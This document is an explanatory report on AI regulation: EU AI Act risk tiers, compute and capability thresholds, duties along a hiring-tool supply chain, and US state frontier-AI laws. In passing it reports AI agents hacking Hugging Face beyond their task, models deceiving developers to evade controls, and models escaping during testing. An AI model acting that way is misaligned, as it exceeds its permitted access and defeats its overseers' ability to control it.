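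Guidance can even weaken companies' incentives if it comes with a credible promise not to legislate. When a government says nothing, companies still face at least a small chance of a law. Ruling out a law reduces their fear of consequences, however good the guidance is. The guidance then has to motivate companies in other ways, such as through reputation, contracts or useful help with testing.

Australia could provide a rough test of whether the prospect of a law affects what companies do voluntarily. The National AI Centre has commissioned its index more than once, so researchers could compare companies' practices before and after the government dropped the mandatory guardrails in December 2025. It would be most useful to compare the high-risk businesses that the guardrails would have covered with those that never expected to fall under them. If the first group cut back on testing while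 the second did not, the prospect of a law had probably been prompting some of that testing.

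## What does flexible, risk-based governance involve in practice?

The committee of MPs and peers that called for a British AI bill wanted heavier duties for riskier systems. The EU has built its whole AI law on that idea. To put it into practice, a government has to:

1. define the harm it wants to prevent
2. choose a way to measure the risk of that harm
3. draw a line above which the risk calls for action
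4. attach duties to whatever falls above the line
5. check that companies carry out the duties
6. revise the line as the technology changes

Few people object to the principle, so most of the arguments are about these steps.

### Defining and measuring the harm

How a law defines harm determines whom it protects. A hiring tool that treated a million applicants unfairly would fall under the EU AI Act, which protects fundamental rights, but not under the American state bills that deal only with catastrophes.

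When writing the Act, EU legislators judged risks by how severe and how likely the harm would be, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Officials can estimate both for some harms. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2 percent of 50,000 applicants a year, 1,000 people lose a fair chance at a job.

Nobody knows the probability of the most severe harms. Suppose a model could help someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths if the chance of this is one in 10,000, but one death if the chance is one in a million. An expert could defend either figure, and the two would justify very different rules.

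Regulators therefore rely on things that are easier to observe, such as what people use a system for, how much computation went into training it, or what it can do in tests.

### Drawing the line by use

The AI Act sorts systems into four tiers, mainly by use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems and add two bans.

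| Tier | Examples | What the Act requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; inferring employees' emotions | A ban, with a few exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Unacceptable risk (added in 2026) | Tools that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | A ban | 2 December 2026 |
| High risk, by area of use | Hiring, education, credit, policing | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and more | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
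| High risk, in regulated products | Safety components of toys and medical devices | Largely the same | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Almost nothing | – |

The separate rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the amendments did not delay them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, and the deadline for the EU's own large IT systems is the end of that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

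Risk tiers based on how AI is used are easy to understand, because an employer knows whether it uses software to choose staff, but the details are harder. In examples from the European Commission, a tool that ranks CVs and suggests the top five candidates is high-risk, even if recruiters can override it. Tools that schedule interviews or only sort CVs into a searchable database are not high-risk. If an update added a "best match" button to the database, the product would probably become high-risk.

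A system in a listed area can be exempt from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not change the classification, so an employer cannot avoid it simply by having a person approve the results, as McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains.

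The developer decides whether the exemption applies, which gives it a reason to understate what its product does. It must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement in 2026, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, refused. They were right to keep it, because authorities would otherwise have no list of the companies that had exempted themselves.

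Sorting AI systems by use works badly for general-purpose agents, which have no single use. A company might buy an agent to write code and book travel, which are minimal-risk uses, and a manager might then ask it to cut 300 job applications down to ten, which is a high-risk use. A list of uses also cannot cover what an agent does without instructions. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face although nobody was using them to attack it.

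Defenders of the Act reply that it deals with agents through the models that power them, because developers of models with systemic risk have their own safety duties. The 2026 amendments also put the AI Office in sole charge of most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, so a single regulator can examine both OpenAI's model and OpenAI's agent. This is a good answer for the largest developers, but it does not help with an agent that a small firm builds on a model too small to count as a systemic risk.

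### Drawing the line by compute

To decide which models count, the EU and California both start from the number of calculations used in training. Engineers estimate this number with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the model.

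Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>

This is above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and below California's of 10<sup>26</sup>. The European Commission would presume that the model poses a systemic risk, while California's law for frontier developers would not cover it. The same model would have stayed just below the EU's threshold if it had been trained on 4 trillion tokens, and would have crossed California's if it had been trained on 42 trillion.

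The main advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. A regulator can check the figure against records of how many chips ran and for how long, without having to judge how capable the model is.

But compute is a weak proxy for danger, and it gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model as capable as the one above would need 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations after one year. After two, it would need 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, well below the EU's threshold, even though it would be no safer.

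Training compute also depends on a model's design, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. If the example model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, its total would fall to 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Training compute excludes the calculations a model makes when it answers a question, although models often do better on hard problems when they work on them for longer.

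Fixed thresholds also become too strict as computing gets cheaper, because ordinary models cross them and their developers face duties meant for the most dangerous models.

Supporters of compute thresholds generally accept all this and see the number as a simple way to pick out models for a closer look. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must also change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it is an exception.

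That reply is stronger for the EU than for California, where the legislature would have to change the number. Even in the EU, somebody has to notice that a small model is dangerous, and these rules don't require its developer to run the tests that would reveal the danger.

### Drawing the line by capability

A capability threshold is based on what the model can do rather than on a proxy. Nine of the twelve company frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 used such thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, for example, covers a model that gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so the threshold does not move when a rival releases a more helpful model.

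OpenAI promises safeguards before it releases a model at that level. For a "Critical" model, such as one that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, it also promises safeguards during development.

Companies set their risk thresholds at different levels. Microsoft rates a model "medium" if it helps someone with a doctorate develop a known weapon. Such a model would cross neither of OpenAI's thresholds if it could not help a beginner or contribute to a new weapon.

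Capability tests can also be inconclusive. Suppose that 20 volunteers try a difficult laboratory task with a model's help and six succeed, while three of another 20 succeed without it. The model may have doubled the success rate, but if it had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear by chance about 23 percent of the time. A larger trial would be more reliable but, as Anthropic found, may finish too late to be useful.

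Defenders of capability thresholds reply that a company can treat a doubtful result as a positive one. Anthropic did this when it switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025. The approach works well while the safeguards are not too burdensome. At higher thresholds, it could require a company to stop training because of an ambiguous test, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise to do that.

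The US government has its own capability threshold, based on the National Security Agency's classified cyberattack benchmark. A model that crosses this threshold is a "covered frontier model" under the June 2026 executive order. Developers can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies, and agencies may share their assessments with the developers, according to the Federal Register.

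Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do well or badly on it. But it also prevents developers from working out for themselves whether a model will be designated, and the public cannot tell whether officials treated two similar models alike. This would be a serious flaw in a licensing system, but it matters less here because designation carries no compulsory duties. Designation mainly lets a developer offer the government early access and choose with officials which partners should get the model first. The order also tells officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

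| | By use | By compute | By capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The EU's four tiers | 10<sup>25</sup> in the EU, 10<sup>26</sup> in California | Company frameworks; the NSA's benchmark |
| When a developer can know the result | When it decides what the product is for | Before training | After testing |
| What a checker needs | The product and its instructions | Training records | Skilled testers with access to the model |
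| What it tends to miss | Agents with many uses | Efficient models | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |

A government can combine these methods. The EU uses compute to identify the developers that need watching. Under its code of practice, those developers then define risk tiers by capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, as METR notes. Because each method fails in a different way, a combination should miss less than any one alone.

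### Who is responsible for a hiring tool

Suppose a small software firm uses the 400-billion-parameter model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells it to a supermarket chain in Spain. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the company that makes a model and the company that builds a system from it can be different, and that each has duties. The supermarket also has duties.

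| | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | 2 August 2025 |
| Developer of the hiring tool | Manage risks throughout the tool's life, use representative data, write technical documentation, make the tool keep logs, assess whether it complies and register it | 2 December 2027 |
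| Employer | Follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants about it | 2 December 2027 |

The tool developer's duties come from a longer list, parts of which appear in Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* and Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*. The employer's duties come from the European Commission's *Article 26*.

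The software firm might adapt the model by training it further on a billion tokens of CVs and job descriptions. By the same formula, that takes 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> calculations, less than a ten-thousandth of the original training. Under the Commission's guidance of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. The firm is far below that threshold, so it is responsible for its hiring tool but not for the risk that the model could help someone build a weapon.

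If the supermarket's staff notice that the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men, the supermarket has to stop using it and inform the tool's developer and the authorities. The tool's developer then has to find the cause, which may lie in the CVs it added or in the original model, and it needs help from the model's developer to do this. The Act requires the two developers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the tool's developer will get.

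This division is sensible because each company is responsible for what it can see and change. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) uses principles such as control and foreseeability to analyse how the Act allocates duties among these companies.

The weakest point in the arrangement is the check before sale. Of the high-risk uses the Act lists, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor. The hiring tool's developer assesses its own product, declares that it complies and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. Unlike with a voluntary pledge, an authority can later investigate and impose penalties. But until someone complains or an inspector looks into the product, the public relies on the company's word, much as it does with the Seoul commitments.

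Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, an employer can also become a developer without meaning to if it sells a high-risk tool under its own name, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk. If the supermarket set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank its applicants instead of using the specialist tool, it could become responsible for the documentation, data and conformity assessment.

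The chatbot's maker might not help the supermarket meet these duties. A company does not have to hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This protects the maker from responsibility for uses it has ruled out, but it could leave the supermarket with duties it has no practical way to meet. In that case, the supermarket's only safe course would be to stop the high-risk use.

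Timing creates another gap. If the developer puts the first copy of its tool on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption ends when the design changes significantly. Developers update AI products often, so many will lose the exemption fairly soon, but the rule still gives companies a reason to rush a product out in November 2027 and then avoid significant changes.

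### The NIST framework

An American employer that uses the tool to fill jobs in Ohio has none of the AI Act's duties, although discrimination law still applies to it. It could turn to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework divides the work into four functions, and the employer could carry out a task like these under each:

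- Govern: name a manager who has the authority to switch the tool off, and write down when that manager must do so.
- Map: list the jobs for which the company uses the tool, and the groups of applicants it might treat unfairly, such as people with gaps in their employment.
- Measure: compare how often the tool shortlists different groups. If it picks 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 60 percent of the men's. A long-standing American rule of thumb treats anything below 80 percent as a sign of possible discrimination.
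- Manage: suspend the tool, have people review the rejected applications, and test a corrected version before using it again.

Because the framework does not depend on any one technology or industry, a hospital and a bank could use the same four functions for completely different systems. The framework gives a careful company a good method, but a drawback of its generality is that NIST does not specify how much risk is acceptable. The employer could measure a ratio of 60 percent, decide to accept it, and still have followed all four functions.

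### Keeping the rules up to date

Lawmakers cannot rewrite a statute every time somebody releases a better model. The EU has four devices for adjusting the AI Act more quickly.

The Commission can use delegated powers to change specified details by itself, including the compute threshold and the high-risk uses. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. By comparison, the 2026 amendments took eight months from the Commission's proposal to entry into force, which was fast for EU legislation.

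These powers are narrow. The Commission can add a high-risk use only if it falls within one of eight listed areas, such as employment or education, and is at least as risky as the uses already included. A companion chatbot for lonely teenagers would probably fit none of the areas, however much harm it did. A new ban always requires legislation. These limits are justified because elected lawmakers should decide what to prohibit, but they make the rules least flexible when a new kind of harm appears.

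The Commission can also use its delegated powers to reduce duties. By August 2027 it must identify cases where EU product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, so that manufacturers do not have to meet the same requirement twice.

Codes of practice fill in the methods. Experts can revise a code as testing improves, while the duty in the Act stays the same.

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new system for a limited time under a plan it has agreed with a regulator. The hiring firm could run its tool at three employers for six months while recruiters judged the same applicants independently. The regulator would see how often the tool and the recruiters disagreed before thousands of people depended on the result. A company that follows the plan in good faith faces no fines under the Act, though anyone it harms can still sue.

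Each EU member state must have a regulatory sandbox running by August 2027, a year later than planned, and the AI Office may set up another for the whole EU. Sandboxes suit small firms with a defined product. They are less useful for a frontier model with millions of possible uses, because a trial at three companies would test very few of those uses.

Review clauses require the authorities to revisit the rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. It must also carry out a wider review by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that.

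The first annual review appeared in May 2026. At a meeting in spring 2025, most of the member states present had told the Commission they saw no need to change the list of bans, largely because the rules were too new to judge. One member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission thought existing laws probably covered the danger and marked it for further monitoring.

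About a year after those meetings, Parliament and the Council banned tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. They acted because such tools were spreading rapidly, and did not wait for the annual review to recommend a change. A scheduled review is still useful for problems that attract no public anger, but it depends on evidence, and there is little evidence about rules that have not yet taken effect.

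### When flexibility becomes delay

The AI Act's duties for hiring tools were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Many companies were preparing for them ten months ahead. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the amendments postponed the duties by 16 months. Someone rejected by a biased tool this winter can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but the AI Act does not yet require anyone to test, document or supervise that tool.

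Lawmakers gave practical reasons. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Without standards, a small developer could spend a lot of money on a compliance method that a regulator later rejected.

Defenders of the delay can also point out that it has a fixed end date. The Commission had proposed that the duties begin six months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council instead chose 2 December 2027 as the start date, which lets companies plan. They left the rules for general-purpose models unchanged and lengthened the list of bans, so this was not a general retreat.

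But the old date was fixed too. Companies that prepared early for August 2026 spent money sooner than they needed to, while those that waited lost nothing, so more of them may wait next time. Each postponement weakens the threat of regulation, as with Britain's promised bill. If the standards are late again in 2027, industry can cite this delay as a precedent for another.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models suggest an alternative. They took effect in August 2025 although no harmonised standard existed, because a code of practice gave developers a provisional way to comply. High-risk systems are harder to cover this way because they come from many more companies in very different industries, and one code could not serve them all. But lawmakers could have kept the original date for a few basic duties that need no technical standard, such as telling applicants that an AI system is ranking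 them.

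## How do voluntary promises become legal duties?

Codification turns a practice that companies had promised voluntarily into a legal duty, and safety frameworks are the clearest example in AI. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, when no law required one. Eight months later, the companies that signed the Seoul commitments each promised to write one. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it.

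### From company policy to California law

Each step made the next one easier. The first frameworks showed that a company could publish its thresholds and safeguards without revealing its secrets. The Seoul pledge gave governments an agreed description of what a framework should contain. When California's legislators took up the subject in 2025, they could require frameworks that most leading developers already had.

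In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than its successor, SB 53 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow the practices they disclose.

California's legislature justified SB 53 by pointing to gaps in voluntary practice. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it found that the major developers had made frameworks an industry best practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". By then, at least eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published the framework they had promised. Most of the eight probably fall below the law's thresholds, so SB 53 mainly binds companies that had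 already published theirs.

The table compares the Seoul promises with the duties in SB 53.

| Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Publish a framework, follow it and review it every year |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Describe the thresholds used to identify catastrophic risk |
| Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the thresholds | No equivalent |
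| Explain how outsiders are involved, if at all | Describe the use of outside assessors, and report their involvement with each new model |
| Publish changes, with reasons | Publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days |
| May withhold some sensitive details | May redact them, but must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years |
| No stated penalty | Up to $1 million per violation |

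SB 53 does not include the strongest Seoul promise, to give up a model that is too dangerous. A developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, but it can go ahead whatever the review finds. But if it promises in its own framework to stop, breaking that promise violates the law.

For example, a developer might commit in its framework to having two outside teams test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. SB 53 doesn't require two teams, but if the developer releases a model that only one team has tested, California's attorney general can sue. The developer could avoid a lawsuit by changing "two" to "one" before the release. It would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, by which time the model could already be in use.

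### What New York and Illinois added

New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and their main duties fall on developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must still report serious incidents and publish basic information about each model. The table draws on SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315.

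| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, as in New York |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
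| Summaries of risks from in-house use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

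California's SB 53 added the most to earlier voluntary practice. None of the major pledges required companies to report incidents to a government or protect employees who raise concerns. Under SB 53, staff who work on serious risks can report a danger to the attorney general, and the largest developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the quarterly summaries, companies must also inform the state about models they use internally but have not released.

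New York's law became weaker before it was finalized. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 under an agreement to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version drops the outside audits and whistleblower protection found in earlier drafts and lowers the fines.

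But New York also created an office, funded by the developers, within its financial regulator. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. If companies' frameworks turn out to be vague, it may be able to require more detail without a new law.

Illinois added a requirement for an audit by someone with no financial ties to the developer beyond a fee, which cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the framework rules. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Under the White House accord of September 2026, by contrast, the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois requirement as part of a broader shift away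 from relying on developers' self-reporting.

As under the accord, though, the auditor checks the company against rules the company wrote. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which may expose weak ones, but the law sets no standard for those controls.

### Incidents and fines

The three laws define a critical safety incident narrowly and in nearly identical terms. The definition covers three kinds of actual harm: death or injury resulting from theft of or tampering with model weights, death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

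If an AI agent broke into another company's servers and copied data without hurting anyone, the incident would probably not meet any of the first three definitions. OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to have been such an incident. The agent's developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth definition describes. The state laws may therefore not cover the type of incident that did most to bring about the White House accord.

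California's penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation regardless of the company's size. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the main duties cover, earns that much in less than a day. The EU can fine a company of about that size up to €15 million, and one with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. A lawsuit by a state attorney general would still be embarrassing and could reveal documents that a company would rather keep private, which probably worries the largest developers more than the fine.

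### The threat of federal preemption

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that three similar state laws have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. But Congress could remove that standard with a single act. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

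If Congress overrode the state laws and required only incident reports, American law would no longer require companies to follow their frameworks, which would stay online as voluntary promises. The president's order against state AI laws cannot override those laws by itself.

Preemption need not weaken the rules. The draft Senate bill of September 2026 would have overridden state laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models, which no state can do under these three statutes. Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Their win probably makes it harder to pass a law that only removes state rules.

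The states have also left room for a federal system. Illinois lets a developer comply with federal rules instead of the state's own act, but only if the federal requirements for incident reports and independent audits are at least roughly as strict. The White House accord would not currently qualify because it does not require incident reports.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. An Anthropic representative said the bill formalised several measures that leading developers already followed voluntarily, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*.

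### Who signed the EU's code

In the EU, the legal duties came before the voluntary code. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI to document their models, respect copyright and, for the most advanced models, manage systemic risks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, has a chapter on each of these subjects and describes in detail how a company can comply. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act applies to them either way.

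The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions went too far.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected instead that a late draft was too weak, because it made assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

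Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. That is an exaggeration, since Meta refused and kept selling its products. But refusing does put a company at a disadvantage, because signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, Bertuzzi noted.

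The code also affects companies that did not sign it. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office now expects a developer either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Meta, which rejected the code, can choose its own methods, but officials will probably judge them against the code.

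### The first months of EU enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Most of the questions were about safety and copyright, and the requests may lead to a formal investigation, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said AI providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their incidents. Uuk reports that it wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission had not announced any fines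 by early December.

These cases have exposed a possible gap in the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the law covers models that escape during testing. A legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) attributes this to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. An experimental agent that hacks a hospital during a test might therefore fall outside the duties meant for the most dangerous models.

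The Commission's guidelines partly address models that have not been released, because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. That works for a model the company later releases, but less well for one it never offers to anyone. The American state laws cover unreleased models more clearly, because they apply as soon as a developer starts to train a large enough model and they include in-house use.

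The AI Office may also struggle to check what companies tell it. Before its new powers took effect, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, signatories warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify figures such as how much computing a company has used.

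The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and under draft rules each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. A company that breaks the rules this winter could still face a fine in the mid-2030s, though a company focused on the short term may give such a distant threat little weight.

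### South Korea and China

South Korea helped broker the Seoul commitments and then passed a law that partly overlaps with them. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. They must also have a system for monitoring and responding to incidents, and report to the science ministry on how they have met these duties.

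Korean officials can therefore see more than the Seoul pledge entitled them to. But the law does not require companies to publish a framework or give up a dangerous model. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and a developer that breaches its safety duties can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct the violation. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Companies such as Naver, which signed the Seoul pledge and published a framework, had already promised more than the law requires.

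China began with binding rules on content. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical document describes a test with at least 2,000 questions, on which at least 90 percent of the sampled answers should be acceptable. The test's categories include political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

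Alongside these rules, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, organised by an industry alliance with close ties to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and be more open about those models, much as Western companies had promised at Seoul.

On paper, this goes beyond what the state requires, because the filing rules mainly cover what a chatbot tells the public. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy goes further still, also covering biological weapons and loss of control.

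There is much less evidence that companies do more in practice. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework by December 2025, and the Future of Life Institute attributed the 2026 grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud mostly to regulation. It is also hard to know how voluntary such work is in China, because a company that needs a regulator's approval for its next product has good reason to join a scheme that officials favour.

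### Does codification teach companies to promise less?

The main argument for codification is that a company can no longer abandon a practice when it becomes inconvenient. This is true of publishing a framework. Under SB 53, a large developer that took its framework offline would break the law, whereas a Seoul signatory that did so would face only embarrassment. But the law does not protect the individual promises in the framework, because the company can rewrite them.

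The main worry is that legal duties make companies more cautious about what they write. A company breaks the law if it promises two outside tests and carries out one, but not if it promises only to "consider" them and carries out none, so a vague framework is legally safest. Annual audits may strengthen this incentive, because auditors cannot report a deviation from a promise with no definite content.

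Companies might also hesitate to try expensive new practices if any voluntary measure could become compulsory for the whole industry, because they would risk having to keep them up forever. However, a company that has already paid for a measure may want its rivals to pay for it too. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for compulsory audits suggests that this second motive matters at least sometimes.

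Changes in the frameworks provide some evidence for both effects. Companies wrote fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but withdrew some of their firmest promises in the same period. xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its framework in August 2025, the month the EU's duties for general-purpose models began. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

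Both cases have better explanations, although the timing fits the worry. xAI's newest model had already exceeded the thresholds that xAI removed, and Anthropic did not cite a new legal duty among its reasons. Anthropic had also published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and kept its older policy as a voluntary document, so it probably did not need to weaken the older policy to avoid a penalty under SB 53.

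Anthropic's two documents suggest another possible outcome, in which companies limit the legal framework to promises they are sure they can keep and put their ambitions in a voluntary one. That would preserve some ambitious promises, but the law would not enforce them. Researchers could look for this by comparing how often each kind of document uses "will" and "may", and checking whether the difference grows once audits begin in Illinois.

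Legislators can reduce the incentive to be vague by setting the minimum content themselves. The American laws list the topics a framework must cover but let the company decide how to address them. The EU's code, which independent experts wrote, is more specific about what a signatory has to do, so a company gains less from promising little. The disadvantage is that the experts have to keep up with the technology, while a company can add a safeguard to its framework as soon as it learns it needs one.

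## Can a broken voluntary promise be punished under existing law?

The White House accord sets no penalty for breaking it. But older laws forbid companies from misleading customers, investors and government buyers, and a false promise about safety can violate them. Because these laws cover misleading statements rather than missing safeguards, a company that promises nothing faces little risk under them. The table shows who can use each law.

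| Legal route | Who can act | What they can win |
|---|---|---|
| Deception under the Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An order to change conduct, often for 20 years; fines mainly for breaking such an order |
| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Damages for investors; fines for the government |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, and people who have lost money or property | A court order or money back; for prosecutors, also up to $2,500 per violation |
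| SB 53's rule on misleading statements | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Government contracts | The agency, the Justice Department and whistleblowers | An end to the contract; up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties |

### Deceiving consumers

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, as Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains. The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone.

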